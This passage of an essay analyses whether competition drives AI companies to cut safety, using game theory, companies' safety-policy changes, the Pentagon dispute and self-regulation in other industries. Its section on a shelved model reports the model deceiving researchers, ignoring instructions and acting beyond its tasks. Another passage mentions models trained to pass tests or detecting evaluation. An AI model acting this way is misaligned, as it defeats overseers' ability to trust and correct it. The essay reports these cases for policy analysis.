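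Customers can change the result. Suppose a company that skips its tests loses trust worth 5 to it, whatever its rival does. Against a careful rival it then earns 9, instead of the 10 it would earn by being careful, and against a fast rival it earns nothing instead of 2. Both companies now do best by being careful. Any loss above 4 has the same effect, as would a fine of that size. If the loss is only 3.5, a company still earns more by being fast when its rival is careful (10.5 instead of 10), but less when its rival is fast (1.5 instead of 2), so the market could settle with one careful company and one fast one.

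A loss of 4 is about 29% of the 14 that the fast company hoped to earn. AI failures seldom seem to cost a provider that much. OpenAI's revenue, for example, grew by nearly half in the quarter when its models broke into Hugging Face. Customers may also never learn that a company skipped its tests. If they have a one-in-four chance of finding out, the loss would have to exceed 16, more than the company earns, to change its decision.

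The loss may also depend on what the rival does. Customers who distrust a fast company can move to a careful one, but if both companies are fast, they have no careful one to choose. Many will probably keep using AI while telling pollsters that they distrust it. Suppose that a fast company loses 5 only when its rival is careful. If both companies are careful, neither gains by speeding up, because it would earn 9 instead of 10. But if both are fast, neither gains by slowing down, because it would earn 2 instead of 5. The industry could get stuck in either position, depending on what each company expects the other to do.

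Caution is also easier to sustain when companies compete over many releases. A company that skips its tests this time can expect its rival to skip them next time. With the profits in the table, it gains 4 once and then loses 5 in every later round, because each company earns 5 instead of 10. If both companies threaten to retaliate this way, both can stay careful as long as they expect, on average, at least 0.8 more rounds (4 ÷ 5). Companies that expect to compete for decades easily meet that condition. Staying careful is much harder if each company thinks the next model might determine who wins, or if neither can see whether the other did its tests.

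### Why other industries don't race to the bottom

Being first to market is valuable in the drug industry too, yet drug companies do not generally compete by skipping safety tests. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) argue that this is because companies in established industries bear more of the cost of their failures. Market forces, liability law and regulation make them bear it. Together, these incentives raise the "bottom" in a race to the bottom to a level that regulators and consumers will accept.

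Askell and her co-authors, who all worked at OpenAI, expected all three incentives to be weaker for AI. This was partly because buyers can't judge a complex model any better than passengers can judge aviation software, and partly because much of the harm falls on people who aren't customers or is too large for one company to pay for.

They also doubted that companies would know how risky their own models were, since nobody can fully explain a neural network's decisions or test it on every possible input. An overconfident company may spend too little on safety without meaning to. Regulators have the same problem, and may be too strict about some systems and too lenient about others. And because AI companies can move abroad, a country that regulates them may only prompt governments to compete for them.

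Markets and courts also respond slowly, which matters most if AI advances in sudden jumps. Askell and colleagues imagine a company whose tools for cyberattack and defence are more than ten years ahead of everyone else's. Such a company could undermine its competitors or seize resources, so it would have little reason to care what customers thought of it.

They don't claim such a race is certain. Their analysis treats companies as if they cared only about profit. They don't believe this, and they warn that treating companies this way can help make it true. They also assume that being first brings at least a moderate advantage. But a company that comes second can copy the leader's research, see what customers want and wait until the rules are clearer, and some economists think latecomers often do better. If being fast against a careful rival earned less than 10 instead of 14, neither of two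 careful companies would have a reason to speed up.

Anthropic's history gives some support to this more hopeful view. It held back its first chatbot in 2022 and still had more business customers than OpenAI by April 2026, so the company kept its place in the industry, however expensive the delay was. But Amodei doesn't seem to think he could repeat such a delay. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports his view that Anthropic would not survive if it held back its models while competitors kept releasing theirs.

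### Five factors that help companies cooperate

Companies cooperate, in the sense that Askell and colleagues use, when each invests enough in safety in the expectation that the others will too. They can still compete as hard as they like on price and performance. A company gains by cooperating if

*p* × *a* + (1 − *p*) × *b* > *p* × *c* + (1 − *p*) × *d*

- *p* is how likely the company thinks it is that its rival will be careful.
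- *a* is what the company earns if both are careful.
- *b* is what it earns if it is careful and its rival is fast.
- *c* is what it earns if it is fast and its rival is careful.
- *d* is what it earns if both are fast.

With the original profits (10, 2, 14 and 5), being fast is more profitable at every value of *p*, even when a company is certain that its rival will be careful. If a fast company loses trust worth 5 when its rival is careful, *c* falls from 14 to 9, and caution is more profitable once *p* is above 75%.

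Each of the five factors changes one term in the formula. Most of the examples below come from OpenAI's *Why responsible AI development needs cooperation on safety* (2019), a summary for general readers. The last column starts from the 75% case and shows how confident a company needs to be after its profits change by 2.

| Factor | What it means | Example | Confidence needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| High trust | The company is surer that its rival will be careful | Companies publish what they put into safety | Still 75%, but easier to reach |
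| Shared upside | Mutual caution earns more | Fraud specialists from different companies meet to compare methods | 50% (*a* rises to 12) |
| Low exposure | A careful company loses less to a fast one | The EU requires lead-free solder, so a maker that still uses lead can't take EU sales from the rest | 50% (*b* rises to 4) |
| Low advantage | A fast company gains less from a careful rival | A maker of non-standard USB plugs finds that they don't fit most devices | 50% (*c* falls to 7) |
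| Shared downside | Mutual haste earns less | After the Three Mile Island accident, nuclear companies set up their own inspectorate | 50% (*d* falls to 3) |

A change of 2 in any of the four profits is enough to make a company cooperate when it thinks there is an even chance that its rival will. This is encouraging because nobody has to eliminate the temptation to move fast. Even a modest change in customers' behaviour could matter if the companies already partly trust each other.

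Trust between AI companies is hard to build. Askell and colleagues point out that real companies invest in safety to varying degrees, and that a rival may not be able to tell whether they have kept an agreement. If one company tests for six weeks and the other expected eight, the second may conclude that the agreement is over. Such suspicion is self-reinforcing, as trust is. It is worst when the leading companies are close together, because a small gain in speed can then change who is ahead.

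OpenAI had tried to reduce the pressure in 2018 by pledging to stop competing with, and start helping, any safety-conscious project that came close to building artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI as capable as people at most work) before OpenAI did. A pledge like this makes losing the race less damaging, at least for rivals that qualify as safety-conscious, but OpenAI decides which ones do.

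### Anthropic withdraws its promise to pause

Anthropic made a bolder promise in September 2023, in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company committed to pause the development and deployment of its models if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before they reached the next level of capability. The promise did not depend on what rivals did, so in terms of the game, Anthropic had announced that it would be careful even against a fast company.

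Anthropic gave up that promise on February 24, 2026. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) attributes the change to a "collective action problem". Anthropic argues that if one company paused while others carried on with weak protections, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the company that paused could no longer do useful safety research. It now lists what it will do by itself separately from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and says it can't commit to the second list alone. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who told TIME that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead".

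The new policy still contains some promises to delay, but they depend on what competitors do. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match its most capable model, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that the model won't cause a catastrophe, or until it loses its lead. If it has strong evidence that all its close competitors can make such an argument about their own models, it will delay until its safeguards are at least as good as theirs. If one competitor finds a better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at a similar cost, it will try hard to match it but won't necessarily delay. The version of the policy that Anthropic issued in July 2026 still included the appendix on competitors.

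Anthropic promises to be careful when it has no close rival or when all its close rivals are careful. It does not promise to wait when a close rival is moving fast, which is the case that matters most for premise 4. Anthropic also admits that it will often lack the information to know which situation it is in. AI companies keep much of their work secret, so when Anthropic is unsure about a rival, its promise will usually not apply.

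Anthropic's decision to give up its pledge is evidence that it expects competition to punish caution, rather than evidence that competition has done so. The company says that the situation it fears, in which it would pause while careless rivals went ahead, "has not yet arisen". It had kept its promise for more than two years without having to pause. Giving up a pledge because of what rivals might do still fits the definition of a race to the bottom, which does not require the rivals to have moved first.

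Anthropic (2026) also gives reasons for the new policy that have little to do with competition. It had expected to know when a model crossed a dangerous level of capability, but often it could not tell. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests didn't prove that the risk was high. A longer laboratory trial that it supported gave ambiguous results, and more powerful models were available before such studies finished. Anthropic also doubted that it could build the strongest safeguards by itself. It cites a report in which the research organisation RAND judged the highest level of security for model weights "currently not possible" and likely to require help from national security agencies. Even a company with no competitors would have had trouble keeping a promise that depended on such safeguards.

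The safeguards Anthropic did introduce are evidence for premise 4. In May 2025 it began applying stricter protections to some models, including automatic filters that block help with chemical and biological weapons. These filters mainly protect people who are not Anthropic's customers, and the company says it could add them without waiting for anyone else. Some rivals have since added similar filters.

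In the same month, though, Anthropic narrowed the security standard for those models so that it no longer covered sophisticated insiders who might steal the weights. Anthropic argued that few employees could manage such a theft, and that outsiders were more likely to misuse a model by getting round its safeguards. That may be right, but a company has less need to break its own standard if it can rewrite the standard just as it starts to apply.

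### Retreats at other companies

OpenAI had already made some of its promises depend on what rivals did. In April 2025 it revised its Preparedness Framework, which plays the same role as Anthropic's policy, to let it adjust its requirements if another leading developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly and check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promised to keep its safeguards at a more protective level.

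The clause is defensible because OpenAI may protect nobody by withholding a dangerous capability that a careless rival has already made available to everyone. The threat to respond could also discourage rivals from being careless, as retaliation does in the repeated game. But that works only if a rival wants OpenAI's safeguards to stay strong, and it may be happy to see requirements fall across the industry. If several companies have clauses like this one, a single careless release could permit all of them to relax their safeguards.

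By July 2026, the leading American AI companies had generally retreated from their commitments to pause if their systems approached dangerous thresholds. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against catastrophic risks from AI, asked seven outside reviewers to grade nine companies on 37 indicators. They found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped these commitments, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*. The reviewers called this "moving the goalposts". Anthropic still came first, with a C+, while OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received a C.

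Several of the reviewers share the institute's fears about advanced AI, and they worked largely from public documents because four of the nine companies did not answer the institute's survey. Different reviewers might have given quite different grades. The finding about pledges is easier to trust because anyone can compare the old and new texts.

Four companies moved in the same direction, as the game would lead us to expect, but they also shared a political climate. Anthropic says that American policy had turned towards competitiveness and economic growth, so each company could have concluded separately that a strict promise would no longer win it favour with the government. A weaker promise also doesn't prove that a company has become less cautious, since it may delete its pledge to pause and still test its next model for just as long.

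### Who would slow down first

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei writes that Anthropic has tried to put "prudence over profit". He now thinks developers must invest in safeguards and also improve their models more slowly, so that the safeguards can keep up. He changed his mind partly because AI had been advancing very fast since about the summer of 2026.

Anthropic has not offered to slow down before its competitors do. Its June 2026 report *When AI builds itself*, by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, argues for keeping open the option of slowing down. Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* notes that, under that report, Anthropic would pause only if competitors at the frontier verifiably did the same. Mowshowitz finds the same position in the company's prospectus, which says Anthropic will admit outside evaluators on its own but will take other measures only if the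 whole industry does. He adds that the company expects to lose to its rivals unless it succeeds in using AI to build better AI, so it sees slowing down alone as a threat to its central business plan.

A company can refuse to go first without being hypocritical, because it can sincerely prefer that everyone earn 10 and still decline to earn 2 while its rival earns 14. But the refusal casts some doubt on the strong claim that customers' trust is worth more than the time lost by pausing. Anthropic has the best-known reputation for safety in the industry, so it should gain more trust than any other company by pausing. If the strong claim were true, Anthropic could profit from pausing alone.

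Karpf suspects that Amodei had a more selfish reason for proposing a joint slowdown. Anthropic was ahead at the time, with two profitable quarters in a row and a share offering on the way, and a slower race might help it keep its lead. Karpf also reports that Sam Altman and Elon Musk, who run two of its main competitors, responded favourably. Their approval is hard to interpret, because a company would welcome a promise of caution from its rivals whether it planned to be careful or fast. A fast company would then earn 14 instead of 5. Only joint limits that the companies could check would show which of them really intended to be careful.

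### The model that OpenAI shelved

OpenAI provided better evidence for premise 4 at the end of September 2026. Drawing on the Wall Street Journal, Gangwar (2026) reports in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra* that OpenAI had dropped its plan to launch the model in October. OpenAI had already built the model, which was expected to be a major improvement on GPT-6 Astra, especially at working without human help. But in internal tests it failed to follow instructions, tried to deceive OpenAI's researchers and took actions beyond the tasks it was given. According to Reuters, OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of the company's standards in tests of alignment, meaning how closely a model's behaviour matches what people intend.

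Competition does not always force companies to release whatever they have. OpenAI chose not to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October, in the middle of a close race, and nothing in these reports suggests that it waited for its rivals to show similar restraint.

The decision probably did less harm to OpenAI's business than the word "cancelled" suggests. OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier in September and two smaller related models, Sol and Luna, the week before the news broke, so it had new products to sell. It released the next version, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, as Mowshowitz noted in his newsletter *AI #195*. Customers therefore waited about a month longer for an improved model. The same decision would have been much harder for a company with nothing else to sell, or with a rival about to take its largest customers.

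Buyers would also mind the fault. A bank does not want an agent that opens accounts without permission and then misleads staff about it. By holding the model back, OpenAI avoided angering customers as well as endangering others, so the case fits the weak claim, that a product needs some safety to sell. OpenAI also had other reasons for caution that autumn, because its models had broken into Hugging Face two months earlier and Florida was already suing it. A model that served its buyers perfectly and endangered only other people would be a harder test of premise 4.

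### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

Anthropic faced a test closer to that one in February 2026, when the US defence department wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to drop the contract terms that ruled out domestic surveillance and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon selects and attacks targets without a human decision. These limits mainly protect outsiders, and the buyer was the most powerful customer in the country.

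Anthropic was punished quickly. President Trump said he had directed all federal agencies to stop using its technology, and the department declared the company a supply chain risk. Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* reports that within hours OpenAI announced a deal to supply models for classified networks. OpenAI said it shared many of Anthropic's concerns, but critics thought its agreement left wide room for military use, including surveillance of US citizens. For this one customer, the result resembled the cell of the table where one company earns 14 and the other earns 2.

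Consumers responded in the opposite way, and Anthropic's Claude app went to the top of Apple's download charts in the days after the company's refusal. People may have been rewarding its principles, or they may have first heard of Claude from the news. Downloads are also weak evidence of adoption, since the app is free and many people never open it again. Still, this is one of the few times a company has visibly gained users soon after refusing something on behalf of outsiders.

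Anthropic went to court, with mixed results. In August a federal district court largely sided with the company, ruling that the government had violated Anthropic's right to free speech by retaliating against it. On September 25 a federal appeals court ruled two to one for the government in a separate challenge to the department's exclusion of Claude.

The majority opinion in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) relies partly on the fact that Anthropic's safeguards work. Restrictions that Anthropic trained into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. Anthropic and the department had also disagreed about whether their contract allowed Claude's use in a military operation then under way overseas. The majority accepted that the department could not be sure the model would perform when needed, and that this was a national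 security risk under a 2018 law on government purchasing. It held that the department had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not to punish it for supporting regulation.

If that ruling stands, a safeguard that limits what the government can do may be a lawful reason to exclude the company that built it. The exclusion also covers contractors' use of Claude in the department's systems, so it affects more than one customer. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. It argues that the decision puts American companies at risk of punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought in late November that the court would probably grant the request, because it had reversed pro-executive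 rulings in three major cases since 2018.

Anthropic's sales don't show lasting damage. In February, its revenue was running at $14 billion a year, or about $3.5 billion a quarter, and from July to September it took in about $17 billion. But demand for its coding tools could have hidden a considerable loss. Nolan reports that Anthropic has warned investors of "significant reputational harm" however the litigation ends, and that customers may delay or abandon purchases or ask for extra protection in their contracts. A defence contractor choosing between two similar models now has a reason to avoid the one with stricter limits.

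Both sides can therefore cite the case. Anthropic refused its government and kept growing, so competition did not make the refusal fatal. But another supplier, OpenAI, was available within hours, so the refusal may have done little to protect the people it was meant to protect. How much it protected them depends on how far OpenAI's own limits hold.

### The least careful company

Critics object that a race to the top can improve the industry's average safety without changing the company that most needs to improve. Even if most companies copy the safest one, the race does not compel the rest to follow.

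How much this matters depends on the harm. For ordinary faults, such as a chatbot inventing a refund policy, the average is a good guide, because most people use the larger companies' products and most of the harm goes away if those companies improve. But a single company can cause a catastrophe. Suppose five companies each have a 1% chance of causing a disaster in a given year. The chance of at least one disaster is then about 5%. If four of them cut their risk to 0.1%, the total falls to about 1.4%, most of it from the fifth company, and it can't fall below 1% unless that company improves too.

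Attackers may make this worse because they can deliberately choose the least careful provider. A customer who wants help breaking into a hospital's network will look for the model with the weakest safeguards, and the stronger safeguards on other models won't protect the hospital.

So far, AI developers have imitated one another's safety practices unevenly. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted safety frameworks broadly similar to Anthropic's within months, but Meta published its first in February 2025, 17 months after Anthropic. In the Future of Life Institute's grades, xAI fell from fourth place to seventh and received a failing grade, as did DeepSeek and Mistral. Mistral objected that the method penalises open-weight models, whose users can add the safety controls that suit them. That is a fair point for a bank with its own security team, but an attacker who downloads the same model can leave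 those controls out.

Defenders of the race to the top can point out that imitation removed more than two-thirds of the danger in the example above. They also deny that imitation was ever meant to work alone. Anthropic hoped from the start that company policies would become industry standards or inform laws, and GovAI credits them with laying a foundation for regulation in California, New York and the European Union. On this view, careful companies show that a safeguard is affordable, and governments can then require it of everyone, including companies that would never have copied it. A legislature would find it harder to require weapons filters if no company had run them at a reasonable cost.

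The reply is good, but it makes the argument depend on premise 5 instead of premise 4. Anthropic itself complains that government has acted slowly and that safety has made little progress at the federal level. Max Tegmark, who chairs the Future of Life Institute, blames the companies. He told Axios that they had stalled meaningful regulation for years, and that the race might not have escalated if they had pushed to turn their voluntary commitments into law. Amodei can answer that he has publicly asked for regulation since 2023 and has been accused of wanting it for his own benefit.

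Defenders also consider what would happen if the careful companies left. In the second part of his essay, Amodei argues that when many organisations can build powerful AI, the risk depends on how they build it. If one of the four safer companies in the example closed, the danger would fall by only about 0.1 percentage points, and the industry would lose a company whose practices may have made the other three safer.

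But a careful company influences its rivals through its products as well as its safety practices. Askell and colleagues expect a leading company to take more risks when a competitor is close behind. Anthropic's filters may have encouraged OpenAI to build its own, but the success of Claude Code also gave OpenAI a reason to hurry.

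## What a shared standard can change

A shared standard could remove the incentive to rush. Suppose a regulator fines either company in the earlier game for skipping its safety tests. To work, the fine has to exceed 4, the most a company can gain by skipping them. With a fine of 6, both companies finish their tests and earn 10 each instead of 5, and neither pays the fine.

Unlike customers, who need a careful company to switch to, a regulator can punish both companies at once.

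If the regulator catches only one violation in four, the fine has to exceed 16. That is more than the 14 a fast company hopes to earn, and a company with no other money couldn't pay it. If the regulator catches three violations in four, a fine of about 5.4 is enough. The regulator can therefore hire more inspectors instead of setting a very large fine, or use a different kind of penalty, such as taking the product off the market.

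### What a standard needs to work

A standard needs clear wording as well as checks and penalties. If a rule says only that companies must "test adequately", a fast company can argue that it complied, and inspectors may penalize a careful company that guessed wrong about what the regulator wanted. Suppose inspectors fine half the companies that skipped their tests, but also a quarter of those that did them. Skipping the tests then raises the chance of a fine by only 25 percentage points, so the fine again has to exceed 16. A rule that companies must run 2,000 listed tests and publish every failure leaves much less room for dispute.

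The standard also has to cover every serious competitor, meaning any company that could take customers from one that waits. A standard that covers only half the industry can leave careful companies worse off than no standard. If the fine of 6 applies to only one of the two companies, the other is still fast, because nothing has changed for it. The covered company earns 2 by being careful and would lose 1 by being fast (5 − 6), so it is careful. It would have earned 5 without the rule, and its uncovered rival now earns 14.

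Finally, the standard has to cover the harm it is meant to prevent. A fine gets companies to do whatever the standard lists. If it lists only tests of whether models invent refund policies, both companies will pass them, but a hospital will be no safer from an attacker who uses their models to break into its network.

### Three meanings of "consistent"

People who ask for consistent AI rules may mean rules that are the same for all competitors, in every jurisdiction, or from year to year.

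Whether a standard treats rivals alike depends on who checks their products as well as on what the rules cover. If one certifier passes products that another would fail, companies will choose the lenient one. *Repurposing the Wheel* (Narayanan, Seymour and colleagues, 2023) draws lessons for AI from standards in five other fields, including banking and medical devices. It recommends that the US government study which outside bodies should supervise certifiers, so that all certifiers judge AI products in the same way.

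Consistency across jurisdictions mainly saves money. If ten states each require their own $1 million test for the same fault, a provider pays $10 million but makes its product no safer than one test would. In *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership*, Amodei (2025) prefers a single federal standard to a patchwork of state laws. But governments may be able to agree only on a weak common rule, whereas a company facing several different rules may find it simplest to follow the strictest one everywhere.

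Whether companies invest in complying with a rule depends partly on how long they expect it to last. Suppose a monitoring system costs $30 million to build and would save a provider $12 million a year in fines. The system would take two and a half years to pay for itself, so a provider that expects the government to repeal the rule after two years won't build it.

These aims can conflict, since a rule that thirty governments have agreed on is stable but hard to update when the technology changes. A rule can also be consistent in all three ways and still require almost nothing.

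### Minimum standards in economic theory

A minimum standard can help even when no company is rushing. In the market for payment agents described earlier, safe sellers leave because buyers can't tell a safe agent from an unsafe one. An unsafe agent is worth $40 a month to the buyer and costs $30 to run, so each sale creates $10 of value a month. If a law bans unsafe agents, the safe sellers come back. A safe agent is worth $100 a month to the buyer and costs $80 to run, so each sale then creates $20 of value a month.

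Some buyers lose from the ban. A small shop that makes few payments might value the safe agent at $70 and the unsafe one at $35. It would have paid $32 for the unsafe agent, but nobody can afford to sell it a safe one for less than $80.

In 1979 the economist Leland analysed minimum standards as a remedy for the problem Akerlof had described. He found that they are generally not the ideal solution but leave society better off in a number of cases. He also warned that an industry allowed to write its own standard will probably set it too high. Even in safety, a needlessly strict standard can keep out competitors and raise prices. Metzger, in a working paper for the US Federal Trade Commission, agreed that buyers' ignorance isn't enough by itself to justify a minimum standard.

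Berk and van Binsbergen (2018) are more pessimistic in *Regulation of Charlatans in High-Skill Professions*. In their model of a market for a scarce skill, some sellers don't deliver what they promise. Standards drive these charlatans out, but the honest sellers then face less competition, and customers end up worse off. The same could happen in AI if only three providers were able to meet a standard and they raised their prices.

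Ronnen (1991), in *Minimum Quality Standards, Fixed Costs, and Competition*, reaches a more favorable result for a market in which companies compete on both quality and price. Without a standard, a cheap company and a high-quality one keep a wide gap in quality between their products to avoid competing for the same customers. A minimum standard forces the cheap company to improve. The high-quality company then improves too, but can't restore the whole gap. The two compete harder, and prices fall relative to quality. Every customer gains, including those who would have bought something above the minimum anyway.

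That result depends on how companies compete. In *Minimum Quality Standards under Cournot Competition*, Valletti (2000) assumes that companies choose how much to sell and let the market set the price, and finds that under that assumption a mild standard makes society as a whole worse off. Economists often use this assumption for industries that can't expand quickly, which might describe AI providers that are short of computing power.

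The case for a minimum standard is stronger when unsafe products harm outsiders. The shop that wanted the unsafe agent for $32 was considering only its own losses. If the agent also helps fraudsters, the ban protects people who had no part in the sale. Ronnen makes a similar point about safety products, which also benefit people other than the buyer.

### How the chemical industry policed itself

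Rival companies often write a standard together because one company's mistake can hurt them all. *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* (Barnett and King, 2008) cites research in which one company's drug recall lowered the share value of 50 rivals by 1%. When Ford or Chrysler recalled cars, General Motors lost more than the company making the recall.

The chemical industry suffered a far worse shock in 1984, when a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Between 1980 and 1990 the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% to 14%. In 1989 its main US trade association started Responsible Care, a safety and environmental programme that all members had to join. The programme's six codes contained more than 100 management practices.

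King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, explain that the codes demanded little. A company had to keep reducing its waste, but nobody specified by how much, and it could comply by using less paper in its offices. Companies assessed their own progress, and no outside check was required. One of the association's board members called this approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and the association had never expelled a member for falling short.

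King and Lenox then measured the results, using government records of toxic emissions from 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 companies between 1987 and 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity and compared each plant with others of its size and type. The companies that joined Responsible Care were dirtier than similar companies that didn't, and they improved more slowly. The difference in improvement was no longer statistically significant when they looked at how companies changed after joining or leaving, so they have better evidence that the programme did no good than that it did harm.

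The whole industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the same ten years, so the association could point to real progress. But it was the non-members whose cuts sped up after 1990. According to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), Lenox thought the industry had become cleaner mainly because of public pressure and more efficient production.

Later research on pollution was also unfavourable. *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013) studied 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001 and tried to account for differences between companies that chose to join and those that didn't. It estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% compared with similar plants outside the programme, during a period when plants in general were cutting theirs by 4% a year.

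The same two economists found the opposite for accidents. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) estimated that membership prevented 2.99 accidents a year for every 100 plants, a fall of 69.3%. Another method gave a figure of 0.66, which would still have saved $180 million a year.

One explanation for the contrast is that accidents harm a company's own staff and equipment, while toxic emissions mostly harm its neighbours. If so, the programme helped where companies already had a reason to be careful but failed where a standard was most needed. An AI standard without checks or penalties might likewise reduce leaks of customers' data but do little to prevent harm to people who aren't customers.

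The association made outside certification compulsory from 2005. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) compared members with non-members at 821 plants before and after the change and found no discernible effect on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic) found no significant effect on accidents at 1,136 plants. Auditors check that a company has a system for managing safety and pollution, but the certificate doesn't require any particular level of emissions. ISO/IEC 42001, the management standard that AI providers show to business buyers, has a similar design.

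Responsible Care may still have done what its members wanted. Barnett and King found that after it began, an accident at one chemical company did less harm to the others. King and Lenox describe how such a programme can act as a "smoke screen", making good and bad companies look alike to outsiders. The improved reputation was partly deserved if accidents did fall. The American Chemistry Council, as the association is now called, reports that its members' employee safety record in 2024 was almost three times better than that of the chemical business overall. But its members may differ from other companies in other ways, so the comparison doesn't show that the programme is the reason.

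### Insurers who paid for fires

The fire insurers who backed Underwriters Laboratories, now known as UL and America's best-known product tester, had a direct interest in honest results. Electric lighting was new and alarming in 1893, when about 160,000 bulbs lit the world's fair in Chicago. In 1894, according to UL's *Our History*, an electrical inspector named William Henry Merrill opened the laboratory above a fire patrol station, with two employees and $350 of equipment. Two fire insurers' organisations supported it.

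TRUSTe depended on fees from the websites it approved, but Merrill's backers were insurers who paid out when a building burned down, so they stood to lose money if he approved a dangerous lamp. *Fire Protection History-Part 49* (Schulte, 2011) reprints a speech in which the fire insurers' president said the laboratory was outgrowing its premises by 1912. The US workplace-safety regulator now approves UL, among other laboratories, to test products, so a private scheme has gained official backing.

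It is harder to say how many fires UL prevented. According to UL's own history (2019), fire insurers were dismayed by the country's fire losses in 1922, despite all the work on prevention. Better lamps and wiring may have prevented many fires while the growing use of electricity caused more.

AI would be harder to certify in this way because a provider may replace its model within months, while a lamp that passes a test can be sold unchanged for years. Insurers also lack the same motive at present, because many are excluding AI losses from their policies instead of paying someone to prevent them.

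### Nuclear operators who inspected one another

After the accident at Three Mile Island in March 1979, the companies that ran American nuclear plants set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect every plant. Barnett and King quote its founding chairman, who explained that "each licensee is a hostage of each other licensee". A second accident at any plant in the country could have closed them all.

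The operators also had money at stake in one another's safety. Under an American law, the Price-Anderson Act, they share the cost of a large accident at any plant, much as Friedman proposes for AI companies. Devanney, a blogger who is scathing about the official regulator, argues that this law made INPO work. He writes that INPO's inspectors were experienced plant operators who knew where to look, and that a plant outside INPO would find it nearly impossible to get insurance.

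Unlike Responsible Care, INPO also had the threat of government action behind it. King and Lenox report that it twice passed its findings about a plant to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the official regulator, which in one case ordered a shutdown.

The main history of INPO, Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), presents it as a surprising success. In *Who the Hell is Regulating Who?* (1996), the Project on Government Oversight, a campaign group, accused the official nuclear regulator of favouring the industry and leaving some "high priority" safety problems unsolved for nearly 20 years. Researchers compared members of Responsible Care with similar non-members, but nobody can do this for INPO because it inspected every American nuclear plant.

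Like nuclear power, AI has only a few leading companies, and a disaster at one could hurt the others. But King and Lenox point out that regulation limited competition between electricity companies, so they lost little by helping one another. An inspector from Anthropic who spent a month inside OpenAI would see its most valuable secrets, so AI companies would probably need inspectors who work for none of them.

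Andrew King worked on both chemical-industry studies with Lenox and Barnett. In the Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, he concludes more generally that the programmes that work have campaigners or the threat of government regulation behind them, use impartial checks, and give members a way to revise the rules.

### Ceilings, test training and outdated rules

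Some critics fear that a minimum standard becomes a maximum. A provider that used to run 3,000 safety tests may cut back to the required 2,000 once every product carries the same certificate. Following the standard may also help it in court, by showing that it did what the industry normally does. In Ronnen's model, the company with the better product improves it further, but only because customers can see the difference and pay for it. If customers can't see the difference, the provider had little commercial reason to run the extra 1,000 tests even before the standard. Reporting how well each product did under the standard, instead of only whether it passed, would give the provider more reason to keep running them.

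Companies may also train their models to pass the tests without making the models safer. If a model gives dangerous answers to 1% of the published test questions but to 9% of new questions an inspector writes on the same subjects, the provider has probably trained it for the test. Inspectors can make this harder by keeping some questions secret and replacing them often. This works less well with a model that can detect when someone is testing it, so inspectors also need to examine what happens after release.

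Early rules may lock in the wrong practice. Narayanan and colleagues warn that a standard tied to one design of AI system may not stay useful for long. They also found that the US workplace-safety regulator can take 10 to 12 years to make a new rule, which is longer than ChatGPT had existed by late 2026. A possible remedy is to update requirements gradually, as cybersecurity standard-setters do when threats change.

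Another answer is to require a result and let companies choose how to reach it. A rule that an agent may misdirect no more than one payment in 100,000 would still apply if the technology changed. It would also avoid the mistake of Responsible Care, which prescribed activities but set no limit on emissions. But regulators can't wait for catastrophes to happen before judging whether a company meets the limit. For the worst harms, they have to require particular tests and safeguards, and rules of that kind go out of date fastest.

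Governments could split the work with private bodies. *What Markets Can and Can't Do for AI Governance*, by Hadfield and Freedman, argues that private governance can do some things government can't, but that other things still require government. Under such a split, a legislature might set the penalties and the acceptable level of risk, while technical bodies revise the tests every few months.

### Rules that keep small companies out

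Large companies may welcome a standard because it hurts their smaller rivals more. If compliance costs $5 million a year, a provider with $10 billion in revenue spends 0.05% of its revenue on it, while one with $10 million spends 50%. This worry is behind Sacks's 2025 charge of regulatory capture against Anthropic. Leland's warning about standards that an industry writes for itself gives the charge some theoretical support.

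In an October 2025 statement, Amodei responded to the suggestion that Anthropic wanted to harm start-ups. He wrote that start-ups are among Anthropic's most important customers and that the company works with tens of thousands of them. He also pointed to SB 53, a California law on the safety of advanced AI that Anthropic had supported. The law exempts companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue, and Anthropic had proposed an early version of that exemption.

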